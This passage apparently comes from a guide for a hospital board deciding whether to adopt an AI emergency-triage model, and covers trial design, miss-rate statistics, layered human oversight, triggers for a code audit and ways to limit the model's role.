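After the trial, senior emergency doctors decide from the full medical records which patients had needed urgent care, without seeing what the model or the nurse decided. The board can then compare the model's misses with the nurses'. If the hospital treated 12,000 emergency patients in three months, 600 of them urgent, and the model missed none, the 3/*n* rule means that it could still be missing up to 0.5% of urgent patients. If only 40 of the 600 were children, it could be missing up to 7.5% of urgent children.

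The board can judge much of this without technical help. It can decide how many unnecessary alarms are worth one urgent patient seen sooner and, before seeing the results, set the highest miss rate it will accept. It can ask nurses whether they would have time to disagree with the model's output on a busy night. It can also recognise when a vendor hasn't answered a question, for example if the board asks how many urgent patients the model marked as able to wait and the vendor replies that the model meets the highest industry standards. The board does need a statistician to check the trial and a lawyer to work out which of the AI Act's dates applies, because the Act lists emergency triage among its stand-alone uses, but triage software can also be a medical device.

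If the board approves the model, the hospital could divide oversight among the three layers that Gaube and colleagues describe. Nurses can override the model for individual patients. A clinical safety officer reviews its monthly results and investigates the case of every patient it assigned to wait who later needed intensive care. A governance committee can restrict it to certain groups of patients or suspend it. The vendor's page assumes that nurses will override the model when it is wrong, and the hospital can test this by planting known errors in a training exercise.

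Any of the following should make the board order a code audit:

- The trial results are clearly worse than the vendor's figures, and the vendor can't explain why.
- The vendor can't show that the version it tested is the version it would install.
- The model gives different results for patients whose records are the same.
- Nobody can say what happens when a reading is missing.
- A fault could kill someone and be too rare for the trial to find.

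Rare faults are a concern with any triage model that can send patients to wait. Suppose the program treats a missing oxygen reading as normal, and this hides a dangerous illness in one patient in 10,000. At 48,000 patients a year, the fault would endanger about five people annually, yet a trial with 12,000 patients would have about a 30% chance of including no such patient. An engineer reading the code that prepares patients' data might find the fault in an afternoon. This board should therefore order at least that limited inspection before the model goes live, even if the trial goes well.

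If the vendor refuses to allow any inspection, the board can reject the model or limit what it may do. For example, the board could let the model move patients up the queue but never down. A patient the model missed would then keep the place the nurse gave her, unless false alarms moved others ahead of her. The nurses might also become less careful if they relied on the model to catch urgent cases, so the hospital would have to keep checking their decisions too.
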